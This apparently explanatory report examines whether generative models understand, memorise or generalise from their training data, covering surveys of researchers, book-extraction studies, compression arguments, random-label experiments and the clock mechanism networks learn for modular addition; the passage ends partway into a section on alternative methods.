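# Whether Generative Models Analyse or Extrapolate from Their Training Data, and What It Means to Understand

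## How generative models are trained and what people disagree about

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of examples, most of them made by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on generative models, as are programs that draw pictures from captions.

People disagree about what a generative model does with its training examples. Some say it analyses millions of works, finds regularities in them, and can extend those regularities to cases that nobody wrote or drew. Others say it stores pieces of the works and recombines them, so the result only looks like the product of understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) connects this disagreement with the uneven record of these systems, which outperform people on some difficult tasks and fail badly on others that people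 find easy. Some observers cite the successes as evidence that the models understand, while others cite the failures as evidence that they don't.

### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. An input, coded as numbers, passes through layers of multiplication, addition and simple transformations to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training procedure is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, using training data (the examples) and a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the network did on an example.

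Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a good model puts most of its probability on "be". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on more text, often through trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the correct next token.

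To generate text, a program gives the trained network a prompt, picks a token according to the probabilities the network outputs, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back in.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data consist of three sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". A very simple language model for them is a table of how likely each word is to follow another. "Cat" is followed once by "sat" and once by "ran", so each has a probability of 1/2 after "cat". "Dog" is followed only by "sat", so after "dog", "sat" has a probability of 1 and "ran" has 0. Every sentence begins with "the", so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its second and third words, each given the word before it. "Dog" follows "the" in one of the three sentences, so "the dog ran" has a probability of 1/3 × 0 = 0, and a program that writes from this table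 can never produce it.

A second model pools the counts for "cat" and "dog" because both words follow "the" and come before "sat". Together, the two words occur three times, twice before "sat" and once before "ran". "Ran" therefore gets a probability of 1/3 after either word, and "the dog ran" gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

| Sentence | Word-pair table | Model that pools "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 1/3 | 4/9 |
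| the cat ran | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| the dog sat | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| the dog ran | 0 | 1/9 |

The pooled model does slightly worse than the table on the training sentences, with an average loss of 1.84 bits per sentence against 1.58. On the new sentence, its loss is 3.17 bits, while the table's is infinite.

Practical word-count models avoid the zero by falling back on shorter contexts, which is called smoothing. But smoothing doesn't have the same effect as pooling. Averaging the word-pair table equally with plain word frequencies raises the probability of "ran" after "dog" from 0 to 1/18. It also raises the probability of "the" after "dog" to 1/6, because "the" is common, which makes "the dog the" three times as likely as "the dog ran".

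The example is a smaller version of one in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), an early demonstration of a neural network doing this task at scale. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* describes word-count models as "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces of the training text, which is the second of the two descriptions taken literally. The paper's own network gave each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers, learned during training, and computed the next word's probability as a smooth function of those lists. Words with similar lists lead to similar predictions, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room". Some sharing of this kind is unavoidable, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 ten-word sequences and no network has room for a separate entry for each. The network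 predicted words better than the best word-count models of the time on two collections of text.

A new sentence doesn't prove that a model is pooling, though. A word-pair table built from "the cat sat" and "a cat ran" can produce "the cat ran", which is in neither. Both sides can therefore accept that language models write new sentences. They disagree about whether the mechanism is closer to gluing or to pooling, and whether pooling at enormous scale would count as analysis.

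### Removing noise from images

Many image generators are instead trained to estimate the noise in a corrupted image. The training procedure takes an image from the training data, picks a noise level, and mixes in random noise: noisy image = a × image + b × noise, where a and b set the level. The network receives the noisy image, the level and usually a caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between that estimate and the added noise. At low levels, the task amounts to cleaning up edges and textures. At high levels, almost nothing of the image is left, so a good estimate has to rely on the caption and on what images with such captions tend to look like.

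To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise that contains no original picture. It has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats this, often for a few dozen rounds. Researchers call these networks diffusion models.

A finished text or image model consists only of parameters and a procedure for calculating with them. It does not look up the training data when it runs, but its parameters can hold near-exact copies of some items, which this report calls memorisation.

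### Training by reward

Next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that the public cared little about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but was amazed by the fine-tuned version released as ChatGPT. To turn a base model into a model like ChatGPT, developers first train it further on selected prompts with good responses, then train it using rewards.

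In this later stage the model writes responses, each response is scored, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The scores can come from people who rank responses, usually through a second network that learns to predict their rankings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Suppose a model attempts a problem sixteen times and gets four right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 1/4. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score's distance from the average, so it raises the probability of each right attempt with a weight of 3/4 and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a weight of 1/4.

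No person wrote those sixteen attempts; people supplied the problem and the rule for checking it. A line of reasoning found in no human text can become more probable because it led to a right answer, so not everything that such a model has learned comes from human data. But reward can only reinforce attempts that occur, and a language model with no human mathematics in its training data would be very unlikely to produce a correct proof. In board games, a system can start with much less. DeepMind's AlphaZero system learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. Neither of the two opening descriptions fits this kind of training well, because the works the model learns from are its own.

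### What does the analysing or the understanding

The verbs "analyse" and "understand" need a subject, and people on both sides tend to switch between three of them.

People who disagree about whether a generative model analyses data may be talking about three different things. The first is the training procedure, which is the only one of the three that goes through the millions of works, and which stops when training ends. The second is the model, the network that training produces, with its parameters fixed. The third is the deployed system, which consists of the model, the steps that encode its inputs and decode its outputs, and any tools it can use, such as a search engine. Someone who says that training analysed the data does not contradict someone who denies that the model analyses anything when it answers a question.

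Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that it matters whether we are talking about a model or the system around it. Suppose a user asks a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and it answers "Burundi". To produce that answer, a program places the question at the end of a script for a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant, and the model supplies a likely continuation. Shanahan argued that the model alone doesn't really know where Burundi is, because assigning a probability to the word "Burundi" after certain other words is different from knowing a fact about geography. He thought one could at least sensibly ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but for a simple chatbot his answer was still no, because it can't check its words against the world or against other speakers.

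Millière and Buckner argue that it is a mistake, which they call the "redescription fallacy", to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because training minimised its prediction error. The loss shaped the network but does not specify what the network learned to do, and later training optimises it for other things too. This objection counts against Shanahan's remark that the bare model only predicts sequences, but not against his point about checking. That point, though, applies less to a deployed system that can search the web or run code than to the simple chatbot he had in mind. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejected a reductionist reading of his earlier paper. He accepted saying that a bare model encodes knowledge, but thought it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs.

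*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a finer division by the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes the model, each physical running copy of it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and a "thread", in which several models may take over one conversation in turn. These distinctions matter most for deciding how many minds there would be, if there were any. The coarser division is usually enough for discussing whether models analyse or understand.

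### The two camps

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) is the best-known survey of the dispute. It dates from the period of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and the first ChatGPT, before large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a regular stage of training.

One camp held that these networks truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet as well as people. Its members cited fluent conversation and scores on tests of language understanding, where PaLM often equalled or beat human performance. Performance had also risen steadily as the networks and their training data grew, and some concluded that further growth in both would be enough to reach human-level understanding. Others argued that if meaning comes from the role a concept plays among other concepts, a network could pick up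 important parts of it from text.

The other camp answered that predicting words teaches the form of language but not its meaning, because the models have no experience of the world and no mental model of it. A language model can use the word "tickle" without having felt the sensation. On this view, the systems resemble libraries or encyclopedias more than thinkers, and people who see understanding in them are repeating the mistake of users in the 1960s who believed Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA understood them.

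Mitchell and Krakauer also gave a reason to distrust the test scores. In one test, a program had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument, and BERT, a Google language model, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that single words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove those cues, BERT's performance dropped to roughly chance. This shows that a model can score well without the ability a test is meant to measure, though not that every high score is misleading. BERT was also far smaller than the models the first camp had in mind.

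Some of the questions that Mitchell and Krakauer drew from all this can't be settled by a test score. They asked whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in such systems at all. They asked whether the systems form something like human concepts, and, if they don't, whether statistical correlations on a vast scale could do the same work. (They themselves leaned towards recognising more than one mode of understanding.)

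### The survey of 2022 and what came after it

To show how evenly the field was divided, Mitchell and Krakauer cited a survey of researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked these researchers in May and June 2022 whether some generative model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also train on images or other kinds of data.

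The question was about what some model could do in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that every model of 2022 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should use, so some of the 49% may have disagreed with the 51% only about the word's meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the number of respondents as 480, but the percentages come from the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily overrepresented, so the near-even split partly reflects who answered.

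Nobody appears to have asked researchers the same question again. The closest later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Yet when respondents ticked the abilities that current systems lack, only 36% ticked understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since 2022. That interpretation is doubtful because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups, and an unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent thinks systems have that ability. For example, 47% of the same respondents did not tick embodiment, even though chatbots have no bodies.

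Later writing shows little agreement. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how researchers talk to journalists, says the field still does not agree on whether a language model must understand in order to predict. *Large language models have learned to use language* states its position in its title. Millière and Buckner (2026) still call the disputes starkly polarised.

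## Memorising and compressing the training data

Researchers can test part of this dispute directly. If a model stores pieces of its training data, it should be possible to extract them. The test needs a definition of "memorise", because people use the word for anything from knowing a date to holding a whole novel. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), written for a legal audience, defines a model as having memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

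### What the definition covers

The copy has to come from the model, so text that the user supplied does not count. When Cooper and Grimmelmann told ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series, it did, but it was equally good at repeating a parody they had just written. The copy also has to be nearly exact, which rules out paraphrases and imitations of an author's style. It has to cover a substantial portion of the original, because anyone might write a stock phrase by chance. Researchers often require 50 tokens in a row, a little more than a sentence of English. It also has to match one specific item, so a model that has learned the usual length of cats' whiskers from thousands of pictures has not memorised any of those pictures.

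Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from three related terms. Regurgitation is the production of a near-exact copy of training data, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that a user caused on purpose. Reconstruction is getting the copy out of the model by any means, including methods that don't use prompts and methods not yet invented. Memorisation is a property the model acquires in training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone runs it. A deployed system can block copied text before users see it, but the model will still have memorised the text.

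A model can memorise text without anyone knowing. OpenAI claimed to have trained ChatGPT's models to avoid memorisation, but in late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 training examples that ChatGPT had already memorised.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains what people can get out of it. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick in the right units and translate the number into English, you will find today's *New York Times*. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that this method would find any text, so the text must come from the measuring instructions. A model is different because most texts cannot be extracted from it. In an example from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, GPT-4 continued an article about New York taxis for hundreds of words with only scattered changes, and the continuation was not in the prompt.

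### What researchers have recovered

The most detailed measurements concern books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the probability that a model given the first half of a passage would produce the second half exactly.

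They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reach only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, a model has to average about 87% per token, a loss of only a fifth of a bit. Models almost never assign such high probabilities to a long stretch of training text unless they have memorised it.

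Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely, and Cooper and colleagues used it to generate a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book. They conclude that authors who call the models copy machines and companies that say the models contain only "statistical correlations" are both oversimplifying. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts, not all successful, to recover books from the commercial systems Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

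Some researchers doubt that recovering a text from a model shows that the model holds a copy. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, point out that the person recovering the text also supplies information. To get passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, researchers put in other passages from it. Haviv and colleagues compare this to using expert knowledge and effort to rebuild a deleted file from a hard drive, and to reconstructing pictures from brain scans. Scientists have reconstructed pictures this way with artificial neural networks that fill in whatever the scan leaves out, and this does not show that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

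This objection is strongest when a long prompt yields a short continuation. It is much weaker for the Harry Potter book, because the researchers supplied only the first few words, which cannot contain the information in the rest of the novel. Haviv and colleagues accept that models encode information about their training data. They mainly ask whether a model is a "copy" in the legal sense, which is a separate question from whether the text can be reconstructed from it.

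### Repetition, fame and the limits of the evidence

In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who helped lead many of the early extraction studies, describes their findings. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones trained on the same data. His team also tested models trained on other data. The larger ones did not reproduce more text from the first models' training data than the smaller ones did, so the increase did not come from better guessing. Models were also more likely to memorise text that appeared more often in their training data.

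The effect of repetition makes sense because each time a text comes up, training shifts the parameters a little towards predicting it. If the text comes up once, later shifts for other texts can erase its wording, but a text that comes up hundreds of times gets hundreds of shifts in the same direction. Fame probably works in the same way. People quote, excerpt and repost a famous novel, so its sentences can occur many times in training data that include the book itself only once. This would explain the memorisation of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, although Cooper and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why models memorise some items and not others. Repetitions are also hard to count because, as Carlini notes, a sequence that occurs only once word for word may have a million near-identical versions.

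Carlini wrote the essay because lawyers on both sides were citing his papers for things they don't show. His team studied privacy, so they looked for phone numbers and addresses, not for creative works. They tried to provoke the worst behaviour a model was capable of, so their results reveal little about its average behaviour. They also reported lower bounds. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found 600 memorised examples among the 1,800 candidates they had time to check by hand. The true number is probably much higher, though some people have cited the result as 600 out of several billion. One in three isn't the overall rate either, since the team was looking for likely cases. Almost everything they recovered from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears in many places on the internet. These studies establish that models memorise some of their training data, but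 they don't measure what share.

### How many bits a model can hold

Another approach is to measure the most information a model could store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from the problem that an extracted output may match the training data without coming from memory. If the training data include the value of 2^100 and a model gives it correctly, the model may have remembered the number or calculated it.

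They solve this by measuring memorisation in bits and subtracting whatever general knowledge would explain. They estimate general knowledge with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model's total loss on a passage is 100 bits and the tested model's is 60, the 40-bit difference counts as memorisation. If the tested model does no better than the reference, the count is zero. The reference model's training data include the tested model's, so the method may not count a famous passage that both have memorised.

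To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences. Random data have no regularities, so a model can only reduce its loss by memorising. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not store training data. With real text, models memorised until they reached capacity and then began to rely more on general patterns.

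Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store an estimated 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can't contain more than a tiny fraction of what it was trained on. But 29 billion bits is enough to hold about 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, even at an uncompressed 8 bits per character.

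The estimate is rough because the networks in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities have fewer than 7 million parameters, and the figure may not hold for much larger ones. Other experiments give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts that a model had seen 1,000 times, and only 0.7 bits after the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which ran a similar test with random labels on another family of networks, got about 0.8. The number depends on the set-up, but at any of these figures the 8-billion-parameter model could hold at most a small fraction of its 15 trillion tokens.

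### A blurry copy of the web

A model that can't hold its training data has to discard most of the detail. In a 2023 essay in the *New Yorker*, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". JPEG is a lossy image format, which saves space by discarding details and approximates them when someone opens the file. Chiang thought that ChatGPT's invented facts were like the errors in those approximations. He also thought that losing the exact words makes ChatGPT look cleverer than it is, because it then has to rephrase, and we take a student who puts things in her own words to have understood them.

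Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that the blur is uneven, since the model keeps some passages almost perfectly and only general tendencies from others. They also argue that models can memorise text even if, as the companies claim, they learn only "patterns". A pattern can be as general as the 3,840-pixel width of frames in a certain video format, or as specific as "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough of these specific patterns has memorised the book.

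Chiang's comparison does not settle how a model fills the gaps left by lossy compression. A JPEG viewer fills them with smooth colour. A program that had discarded a long list of sums could guess answers that look like the others, or it could calculate them. Chiang recognised this and argued that the language models of the time had not learned arithmetic, because they made many more mistakes when the numbers had more digits. His evidence applied only to those models and not to lossy compression in general.

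### Compression as understanding

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin treated a scientific theory as a computer program that reproduces the observations, and held that it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. On this view, understanding something means compressing it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing an excerpt of Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would need something like intelligence to do it well.

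Language models fit this idea closely because prediction and compression are nearly the same task. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can use a method called arithmetic coding to transmit a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. Lowering the loss in training therefore also shortens the code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that a language model trained mainly on text compressed image patches and speech recordings better than PNG and FLAC, two standard formats for such data. But the main compression figures left out the size of the model, which was far larger than the files.

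The minimum description length principle counts both. Freeborn uses it to say what separates learning from memorising. If D is the data and H is a hypothesis about them, the total length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis compresses the data only if this total is smaller than L(D), the length of a plain list.

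Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log2(113), or about 6.8 bits, so a list of all the answers in a fixed order takes about 87,000 bits. In many programming languages, the rule can be written as "(a+b)%113", which is nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits each. The rule gives every answer correctly, so no exceptions need to be listed.

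| How to describe the answers | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List them all | 0 | 87,087 | 87,087 |
| List a + b and b + a only once | about 100 | 43,929 | about 44,000 |
| Give the rule | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Give the rule, when 128 answers in the data are misprints | 72 | 2,619 | 2,691 |

The description in the second row uses a real regularity, but it still lists thousands of answers. In the last row, each misprint takes about 20 bits to record, 13.6 for its position and 6.8 for the wrong answer. The rule plus a list of exceptions is still over thirty times shorter than the full list, and it separates the regularity from the misprints. Pooling "cat" and "dog" in the earlier model involved a similar trade-off, since it slightly raised the loss on the training sentences but left fewer probabilities to store.

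Memorising can also be the best way to compress. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 bits to encode using only general knowledge of English. Storing it also takes about 1,000 bits, which saves nothing if the passage occurs once in the training data but saves nearly 500,000 bits if it occurs 500 times. A perfect compressor would therefore memorise famous passages, so finding them in a model does not show that it has failed to compress the rest of its training data.

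A bigger difficulty is measuring L(H) for a neural network. Freeborn trained a small network on these sums, and just the numbers that encode its inputs would take more bits to store than the full list of answers. Measured by file size, this network has not compressed the data, even if it has learned the rule. Someone who says a network has compressed its data must therefore mean there is a short description of what the network does. To find that description, researchers usually have to examine the network's internal workings or test it on new cases.

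### Compressing with the wrong cue

Even a short description can rely on an accident of the data. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. All but 20 of the photographs show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The hypothesis "grass means cow, sand means camel" might take 100 bits to state, and each exception takes about 10 more, for a total of about 300. This is good compression, but the hypothesis will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

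Suppose that a description of the animals' shapes gets every photograph right but takes 2,000 bits. For these 1,000 photographs, the background rule and its exceptions take fewer bits, so the background rule is the better choice under the principle. With 100,000 photographs and the same share of exceptions, the 2,000 exceptions take about 17 bits each, or over 33,000 bits in total, and the shape description is much shorter. More data can therefore correct a bad cue, but only if the data include exceptions. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the background rule stays shorter however many photographs we add.

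Researchers call this shortcut learning. BERT did it when it relied on words such as "not" in the argument test, and image classifiers can do it by relying on texture or background. Freeborn concludes that compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding, because it also matters what the compressed description captures. He describes a shortcut as compressing "noise rather than signal", but that isn't quite right for the cow photographs. The background rule captures a real regularity, that cows tend to be photographed on grass, but it doesn't capture what makes an animal a cow.

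Freeborn therefore adds a test of whether the system still gets the answer right when we change things that should not affect it, such as the background or the lighting. A system that relies on the background will fail, and so will one that has memorised individual photographs. Someone has to decide what should not affect the answer, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on what we are interested in. If we wanted to know where a photograph was taken, the grass would be the right cue and the cow a distraction. We can't judge from the number of bits alone whether a model has understood its data, because we also have to say what it was supposed to understand.

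## Generalising from the training data

A model that has memorised some of its training data may still do well on cases it has never seen. To measure this, researchers test the model on examples they kept out of training. A good score suggests that the model has learned something more general than a list of its training examples. It's hard to explain why networks get good scores, though, because many are large enough to store the whole list.

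### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label, so that a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, still learned to predict every random training label correctly.

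| Labels used in training | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The last figure is roughly what guessing would give. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels.

The network has room for the labels. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs, and a random label from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to store, so all the labels take about 166,000 bits. Even at 0.7 bits per parameter, the lowest of the earlier estimates of capacity, a network of this size could store over a million bits. Researchers were surprised that the same network did so well on new photographs when the labels were true.

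The usual explanation of generalisation used to be that a model can choose only from a limited set of rules. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible rules for sorting photographs into two classes, and we label 20 photographs by flipping a coin. Each rule has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels, so the chance that any of the 1,000 rules does is at most about 0.1%. If one of the rules matches 20 real labels, the match is probably not a coincidence, and we can expect the rule to work on other photographs. But this argument fails for a network that can match any labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the fallback that training in practice reaches only a simple subset of the rules a network could represent, but rejects it because training did fit random labels.

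Another explanation was regularisation, meaning additions to training that discourage a model from fitting noise. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that only parameters that keep lowering the loss stay large. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the network generalised well without regularisation, classifying 85.75% of new photographs correctly. Adding weight decay raised this only to 86.03%, and also training on randomly cropped versions of the photographs raised it to 89.05%.

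Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can therefore learn a regularity from the true labels while memorising the random ones. Even when every label is random, it can learn something useful. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), the network's parameters align with the main ways in which the photographs vary, which can help when researchers later train it on other photographs.

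Generalisation also depends on a model's size. Freeborn explains that as modern networks get more parameters, their error on new cases often falls, rises around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks predicted only the first fall, because very simple models miss regularities, and the rise, because larger ones start to fit noise. In simple cases that can be worked out mathematically, a model just large enough to fit the data has only one way to do so, and noise can make that fit very irregular. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and the training procedure tends to find one with small parameter values, which is usually smoother.

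### Delayed generalisation

Memorising and generalising are easier to separate when they happen at different times. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues trained it on half the table and tested it on the other half.

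After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of the training half right. It showed almost no sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, when its accuracy there began to rise, reaching nearly 100% after about a million. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Power and colleagues called it "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for deep understanding.

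The delay was longer when the network was trained on less of the table. On a table of ways to reorder five objects, networks trained on about 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data that Power and colleagues removed. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and on the new ones rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training.

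The networks never generalised on some tables. When the rule was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training entries but failed on the rest, even when trained on 95% of the table. Training therefore won't always find a rule, even a short one, and a perfect score on the training data doesn't show whether it has.

### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works internally to find out what it had learned. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon got all of these roughly 3,800 sums right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the others right too.

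The method that Nanda and colleagues found works like a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. On a clock face, 10 is at an angle of 300° and three hours is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full circle plus 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles gives the remainder automatically because a full circle brings the hand back to where it started.

The network stores the position of each number as a cosine and a sine. For a number a, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the size of each step around the circle. Adding 1 to a turns the point by the angle w, and adding 113 turns it by exactly k full circles. To add a and b, the network combines their cosines and sines using two identities from school trigonometry:

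cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For the meeting, the first identity gives cos(300°)cos(90°) − sin(300°)sin(90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, which is the cosine of 30°.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens only when c is the remainder of a + b, so the right answer gets the highest score.

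With one circle, the right answer may score only slightly higher than a wrong one. If k is 1, the next number along scores 0.998, and a small error in the network's arithmetic could give that number the highest score. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. The table shows the effect for 110 + 5, which is 2 modulo 113, if all five circles count equally.

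| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Total score with the five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 18 | 0.630 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 18 and 99, which tie. Only the right answer gets the full score on all five circles, so it now leads by a wide margin.

### Evidence that the network uses this method

A pattern in a network may have no effect on its output, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the circles mattered. They compared the network's calculations with the formula. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in the numbers inside the network that should equal multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and 95% of the variation in the final scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on new sums fell, which suggests that the other 5% was mostly noise.

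They then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five circles from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the network's internal activity that carry the cosines and sines for the five circles. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These tests are much stronger evidence than a resemblance because they show that the network's success depends on the circles.

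Nanda and colleagues used the same technique to explain the delay. At earlier stages of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five circles, and how well it did on the training sums without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the circles. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circles and relied on them more and more for the training sums, although its loss on new sums hardly changed. That loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been drowning out the general method.

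This network learned a method instead of storing its answers as a list. The method gives correct answers for about 8,900 sums that were not in its training data. But those sums only fill the gaps in one table, and each of the 113 numbers in that table appears about 68 times in the training sums. The network can't add 113 and 114, because it has no symbols for them.

### Other methods for the same sums

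Later researchers found that networks can learn the same sums in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer on sums modulo 59. One used the clock method. The other, which had a simplified form of attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input), used what the researchers call the pizza method.

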